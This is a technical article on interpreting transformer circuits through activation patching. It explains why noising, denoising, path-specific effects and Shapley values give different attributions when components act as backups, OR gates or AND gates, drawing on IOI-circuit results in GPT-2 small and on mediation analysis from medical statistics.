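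Later components can also make the damage worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Corrupting only the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

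### Preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies a standard example from philosophy in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit the bottle at once. Either one alone would have broken it, so neither throw passes the counterfactual test of whether the bottle would have survived without it. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw is clearly the cause, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of preemption.

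Mueller adds that ablating one component at a time would find the primary cause and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. With a perfect backup, as in the network with M and D, noising finds neither. Mueller proposes combining noising with denoising, following Heimersheim and Nanda. Denoising finds M but still misses D.

In another of Mueller's examples, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved his life. It affects his survival by two routes that cancel, like the two paths from M to the output. Reading a circuit edge by edge can therefore mislead, because two strong edges in a row don't guarantee that the first component has much effect on the output.

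### Holding later components at their clean values

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, borrow a solution from the theory of *actual causality*, which asks what caused a particular event. To test whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. With that fixed, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In this theory, a variable held fixed in this way is called a "witness".

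In a network, the witnesses are components downstream of M. The experimenter pins them to their clean values, W(a), in a noising experiment, which gives

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).

In the backup network with D as the witness, this is 1 − 0 = 1, the effect along M → Y.

A pinned witness keeps the value it had in the clean run so that it can't respond to the patch, whereas a recanting witness has to take two values at once. The two concepts are unrelated despite the shared name. In the example, D is the pinned witness, and pinning it turns M into a recanting witness, because D keeps the value it has when M is 1 while Y receives M as 0.

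An experimenter rarely knows in advance which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average over many choices. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74 under plain noising, which wrongly ranks the backups higher. With witnesses included, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This ranking matches Wang and colleagues' path patching results.

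Pinning works for preemption but not for overdetermination. In the earlier example, either of the two parallel components is enough to produce the output, so corrupting one while pinning the other to its clean value still leaves the output unchanged.

Pinning can also remove effects that belong in the explanation. The S-inhibition heads work largely by redirecting the name movers, so pinning the name movers to their clean values removes most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. Averaging over different sets of witnesses reduces this problem, but the result mixes effects along different sets of paths.

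Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues built these ideas into a circuit search called JuntaLearner. It patches sets of heads together, learns which sets have large effects, and gradually makes the sets smaller. Pinning witnesses is optional. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and graded the circuits in three ways:

- *Removal*: how much performance the model loses when they corrupt the circuit
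- *Faithfulness*: how much performance remains when they corrupt everything else
- *Specificity*: how much more corrupting the circuit hurts its own task than the other tasks

With one fixed configuration per model, the search scored 0.65 for removal, 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.48 for specificity. Ranking heads by their separate noising effects did almost as well, scoring 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Compared with training on single heads, starting with large sets improved all three scores in every model, which suggests that joint effects do matter.

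Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. The fixed configurations for all three models pin nothing. One possible reason for these results is that pinning the backups stops the model from compensating during the search, but the removal score lets every component outside the circuit recompute, so the model can compensate when it is scored.

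## When path-specific effects attribute behaviour more cleanly, and when they do not

Holding later components at their clean values recovers M's contribution in the backup network, but it doesn't recover the contributions of two parallel components that can each produce the output alone. In general, path-specific effects improve on whole-component effects when a later component reads the patched one and changes its behaviour in response, because an experimenter can then separate the patched component's effect from the later component's response. They don't help when the difficulty comes from how the output combines its inputs.

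### Two shared readouts

Take two networks in which M and B both copy the input a, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Neither component reads the other. The networks differ only in the readout:

- OR readout: Y = max(M, B), which is 1 if at least one component is 1
- AND readout: Y = M × B, which is 1 only if both are 1

Here are M's scores next to those from the backup network, in which D supplies whatever M fails to supply:

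| | Backup network | OR readout | AND readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising effect of M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| INT | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Loss when both components are corrupted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss along M → Y in the clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gain along M → Y in the corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The experimenter can tell the backup network from the OR readout only by cutting M → Y in the clean run, because restoring M → Y in the corrupted run gains 1 in both. In the backup network, the cut removes the whole output, since M supplies all of it and D does nothing until M itself fails. With the OR readout, the cut leaves the output unchanged, since B carries the same answer as M all along.

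The partner's score also differs, since restoring B alone raises the output by 1 while restoring D alone leaves it unchanged. But in a real model many components have a positive denoising effect, so a positive score doesn't show which of them duplicate M.

A different circuit can produce the same noising and denoising effects as the AND readout. Suppose that M feeds a later component D = R × M, and that only D feeds the output. M again has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, but its whole effect on Y now goes through D instead of the direct path. The induction head L5H5 has similar scores on the IOI task (1.08 for noising and 0.02 for denoising), and path patching showed that it acts through the S-inhibition heads.

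Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for a similar problem, distinguishing *mediation* from *amplification*. D mediates M's effect on Y if D = 2M and Y = D, and amplifies it if D = M and Y = M + D. Corrupting M so that it falls by 1 lowers Y by 2 in both cases. Applying the same corruption only along the direct path M → Y leaves Y unchanged under mediation but lowers it by 1 under amplification.

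Path-specific effects do not help to divide the credit between M and B in the OR and AND networks. M's only route to the output in these networks is M → Y, so its path-specific effect is the same as its whole-component effect. With the OR readout, M and B each score 0 in the clean run, although together they account for the whole output. With the AND readout, they each score 1, which adds up to twice the total effect.

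Apart from normalisation, a transformer's logit difference is a linear function of the final residual stream, so the components' direct contributions to it add up. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 gets a score of 1, whatever the other components do. OR-like and AND-like combinations arise mostly inside later attention heads and MLPs, or when the experimenter measures probabilities instead of logits.

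### AND gates and OR gates

The names of these readouts come from Heimersheim and Nanda, who imagine a component C that computes either "A and B" or "A or B". Noising reveals both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. They suggest that AND gates occur where one head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where heads are redundant, as with backup heads.

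The picture of AND and OR gates is a sound guide to which experiment will find which components, but it is too coarse to describe the mechanism, since a backup and a permanent duplicate both look like OR gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted heads in the IOI circuit in pairs to test whether they combine like inputs to an AND gate. An AND gate has a negative cross-interaction, because once one input is corrupted, the other can contribute nothing. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head fit this prediction. But all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction. The negative name movers lower the output, and neither type of gate describes a component that does that.

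Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the reading to edges. They run a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and sort the edges that it finds:

- edges found only by noising belong to AND gates
- edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates
- edges found by both belong to ADDER gates, which sum their inputs

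They then checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge into an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge into an OR gate did very little. Almost all the edges into an OR gate came from components that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, whereas AND gates usually combined different functions.

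Circuit searches can also disagree because of these gates. A small circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the model's behaviour, and a noising search may keep a different edge each time. When Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising, their circuits varied less between random seeds, and removing the circuits damaged the model more. However, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better.

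Because this method scores edges, it wouldn't mislabel the backup network as an OR gate. The edge M → Y matters in both runs, so it counts as an ADDER edge, which is correct for Y = M + D. But the method would get D's own inputs wrong. Corrupting M → D changes the output in the clean run, while restoring it in the corrupted run does nothing. The reverse is true of R → D. The method would therefore label M → D as AND and R → D as OR, but D responds to "R and not M", and none of the three gates includes "not".

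The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size.

### Why path effects need not add up

A path's measured effect depends on what the other paths carry. This is why, in the two-layer network with f₀(x) = x and f₁(z) = z², the separate losses summed to 16 and the separate gains to 12, although the total effect is 14.

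We can force the scores to add up by restoring the paths one after another and leaving each one restored. The output then climbs from its corrupted value of 6 to its clean value of 20, and the steps must sum to 14. But the size of some steps depends on the order:

| Path | Longest path restored before x → f₁ → Y | Longest path restored after it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → f₀ → f₁ → Y | 5 | 7 | 6 |
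| x → f₁ → Y | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| x → f₀ → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The two paths through f₁ meet inside the square, and whichever comes second gets the extra 2. Nothing in the network favours either order.

Statisticians face the same choice. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls scores *cumulative* path-specific effects if they come from changing the paths in a fixed order, and *natural* path-specific effects if they come from keeping every other path at its reference value, which requires no order. Only the cumulative effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect, but they depend on the order chosen.

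In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Rhian Daniel and colleagues counted the ways to split a total effect among paths. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, there are four paths from treatment to outcome, as in the two-layer network. When we measure the effect along one path, each of the other three can carry its treated or untreated value, so each path has 2³ = 8 possible effects. Choosing one effect for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these sums equal the total effect in every model, one for each order of switching the four paths from untreated to treated. With n mediators there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! such decompositions, so three mediators allow 40,320.

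Medical researchers have fewer decompositions to choose from, because recanting witnesses rule many of them out. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020) groups the paths into bundles whose effects ordinary data can identify. K mediators give K + 1 bundles, which can be ordered in (K + 1)! ways, so two mediators give six decompositions. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) also presents its decomposition as one valid choice among several. Someone with a network's weights can compute all 24 decompositions exactly, so full access solves the identification problem but leaves more decompositions to choose between.

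The choice of decomposition sometimes hardly matters. Daniel and colleagues studied heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 Russian men, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as the mediators. Heavy drinking raised systolic pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg. The effect through the enzyme alone ranged from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg across all eight versions, and the direct effect ranged from 5.07 to 5.25. There was little sign of interaction in the data, so all 24 decompositions gave similar results. An experimenter can make the same comparison in a network by measuring a path's effect once with the other paths clean and once with them corrupted. If the two results are close, the background probably matters little, although mixed backgrounds could still give different results.

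### Sets of components

The effects of whole components don't add up to their joint effect either. The noising effects of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit sum to 5.66, but corrupting all 26 together has an effect of 4.75, and corrupting all 144 heads has an effect of only 3.68. On 860 of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' 1,000 prompt pairs, corrupting every head had a smaller effect than corrupting the circuit, so a few odd prompts don't explain the difference.

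The 118 heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 when the circuit works and hurt by 1.08 when the experimenter corrupts it, so no single number describes their contribution. These two effects differ by about 2.5, which is the size of the cross-interaction between the circuit and the heads outside it.

In the Greater-Than task the error goes the other way, since the joint cost of replacing MLP1 and MLP2 (1.107) exceeds the sum of their separate costs (0.374 and 0.517). An earlier study of the task had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, in which each relies on the ones before it. In a chain, removing one MLP deprives the next of its input, so the cross-interactions should be negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured them for every pair of the first four MLPs:

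| | MLP1 | MLP2 | MLP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | −0.286 | −0.391 | −0.361 |
| MLP1 | | 0.216 | −0.039 |
| MLP2 | | | 0.134 |

MLP0 behaves like the start of a chain. MLP2 has a positive cross-interaction with both MLP1 and MLP3, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2 partly compensates for them. The signs were the same when the researchers used values from the paired prompt instead of averages.

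The ambiguity between the backup network and the OR readout arises here too. MLP2 might do more when MLP1 fails, or the two might always carry overlapping information that later components read together. An experimenter could test this by corrupting MLP1 while holding MLP2 at its clean value. The drop in performance would exceed 0.374 if MLP2 normally compensates by changing its output, and would stay at 0.374 if MLP2 doesn't respond to MLP1.

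Patching a set of components together is the simplest way to measure their joint effect, and it avoids dividing that effect among them. But the experimenter has to choose the right set. Adding an idle component leaves the joint effect unchanged, so a large joint effect doesn't show that every member contributes. If the set leaves out a backup component, the whole set can look unimportant.

### Averaging over orders

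If a study needs one score per component and the scores have to add up, the standard solution is the *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be restored. Let v(S) be the output when the components in S are clean and the other components under study are corrupted. For component i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

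where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley values can also be computed with paths as the players. For the two-layer network they are 6, 6, 1 and 1, as shown in the average column of the table above. A path's effect gets a weight of 1/4 when the other three paths are all treated or all untreated, and 1/12 in each of the six mixed cases. Daniel and colleagues arrived at the same weights by averaging their 24 decompositions. They add that they know of no experiment that would produce such an average when there are two or more mediators. They also suggest reporting how much the versions of an effect vary, which for the longest path would mean giving 6 with a range of 5 to 7.

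Medical researchers also use this average for diseases that develop in stages. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, consider patients who may die directly or after an illness. A drug's effects along these two paths don't add up to its total effect on deaths, because a patient who dies directly can no longer fall ill. A Shapley average over the paths gives effects that do add up to the total.

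*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the idea inside a transformer by dividing the importance of an attention head among its queries, keys and values, each of which can be clean or corrupted. This gives only eight combinations, so an exact calculation takes little compute. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit give about 67 million, so an experimenter would have to sample orderings of the heads instead.

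Shapley values discard the distinction we set out to make, which is a worse problem than the compute they need. M and B each get 1/2 with either the OR or the AND readout, even though corrupting just one of them does nothing in the OR network and destroys the behaviour in the AND network. For the two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the Shapley values are about 3.5 for the IOI circuit and 0.2 for the rest. The 0.2 is the average of a benefit of 1.44 and a harm of 1.08, so it makes an important group appear to contribute almost nothing.

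The values also depend on what later components do while the experimenter corrupts earlier ones. In the backup network, M and D each get 1/2 if D recomputes whenever it isn't itself corrupted. If D stays at its clean value instead, M gets 1 and D gets 0. Neither answer is wrong, and the formula doesn't determine which to use.

Some related averages give an idle component a nonzero score. One version of the method by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues corrupts random sets of components, all of the same size. A component's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Suppose there are two components, one idle and one with an effect of 1, and each set contains one component. The idle component then scores 0 − 1 = −1. The researchers acknowledge this problem and use only the ranking of the scores.

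Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide a fixed total, such as when splitting a head's importance among its three inputs. They give equal weight to every patching order, including orders that pass through many hybrid states. The separate measurements are more useful than their average for finding out how a mechanism works.

### Which effect answers which question

| Question | Measurement | Check to run beside it | Sign that the answer is unreliable |
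|---|---|---|---|
| Does the intact model need this component? | Noising effect | Repeat with later components held at their clean values | The loss is small, but the denoising effect is large or the repeat gives a much bigger loss |
| Can this component restore the behaviour in the corrupted run? | Denoising effect | Look at the right answer's log-probability separately | The logit difference rises but the right answer becomes no more probable |
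| What does the component contribute directly? | Loss along M → Y in the clean run, with everything later held fixed | Measure the same path in the corrupted run | The two results differ by more than normalisation can explain |
| Does the effect take this route? | Path patching along the whole route | Keep this route clean and corrupt the others | Each edge has a strong effect but the complete route doesn't, or the result depends heavily on the background |
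| What does this group do together? | Joint noising effect | Compare it with the sum of the separate effects and with the effect of a larger set | Corrupting more components does less damage |

**Necessity.** A large noising effect is good evidence that the model relies on a component for prompts like the ones tested. A small effect is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on it, as the name mover L9H9 shows. Holding later components fixed will expose a backup, but to expose a permanent duplicate the experimenter also has to corrupt the suspected partner.

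A large loss can also come from a component that serves many tasks. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues tested a gradient-based ranking method on five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B. On four of them, corrupting the circuits it found damaged the intended task as much as corrupting those found by the best methods. But on three of the five, corrupting the circuit harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. Running the same patch on an unrelated task is therefore a useful check.

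**Sufficiency.** The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply breaks the model will lower that probability, and so raise the logit difference, without restoring anything. The log-probability of the right answer shows when this has happened.

A small denoising effect may mean only that the component needs other components to be clean too, as the copying head does in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. An experimenter who suspects this can test it by restoring the components together, rather than concluding that none of them matters.

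Path-specific effects are most dependable in a transformer when they measure a component's direct contribution to the output, because the direct routes meet in a sum. If the clean and corrupted runs give different estimates of that contribution, the output measure may be at fault, and switching from probabilities to logit differences may remove the discrepancy. A component with a small direct contribution can still be important. If its noising effect is large, as with the S-inhibition heads, the experimenter should look for the indirect route that carries the effect.

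To test a named route, the experimenter should patch the complete route rather than infer its effect from strong edges. According to Mueller, that inference would be safe if every path from the first component to the output passed through the second, and the first could produce every value the second can take. Single heads and neurons will rarely meet this condition because so many routes bypass them.

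Patching a route in the clean run and leaving only that route clean are also different tests. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the answer comes back when the experimenter restores two connections, from "Nobel" to the copying head and from "Peace" to the neuron that produces "Prize". If the experimenter instead corrupts everything except the circuit, the connection from the head to the neuron must also stay clean.

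To find out how an intermediate component gets its value, it may be better to measure effects on that component than on the final answer. Mueller examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next number" but showed no inputs to it, because the search had kept only components that changed the final prediction. When Mueller measured that feature's activation instead, a chain appeared in which early features detected particular numbers, later ones detected lists of numbers, and still later ones detected increasing sequences.

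The joint effect of noising a group of components includes interactions that single scores miss, but the experimenter has to choose the group, and single scores are a poor way to do it. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a test on ten heads from the IOI circuit, each patched by replacing its output with its average. The name movers L9H9 and L10H0 and the previous token head L4H11 had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed noticeably in pairs. Choosing the heads with the highest single scores would have left out all three.
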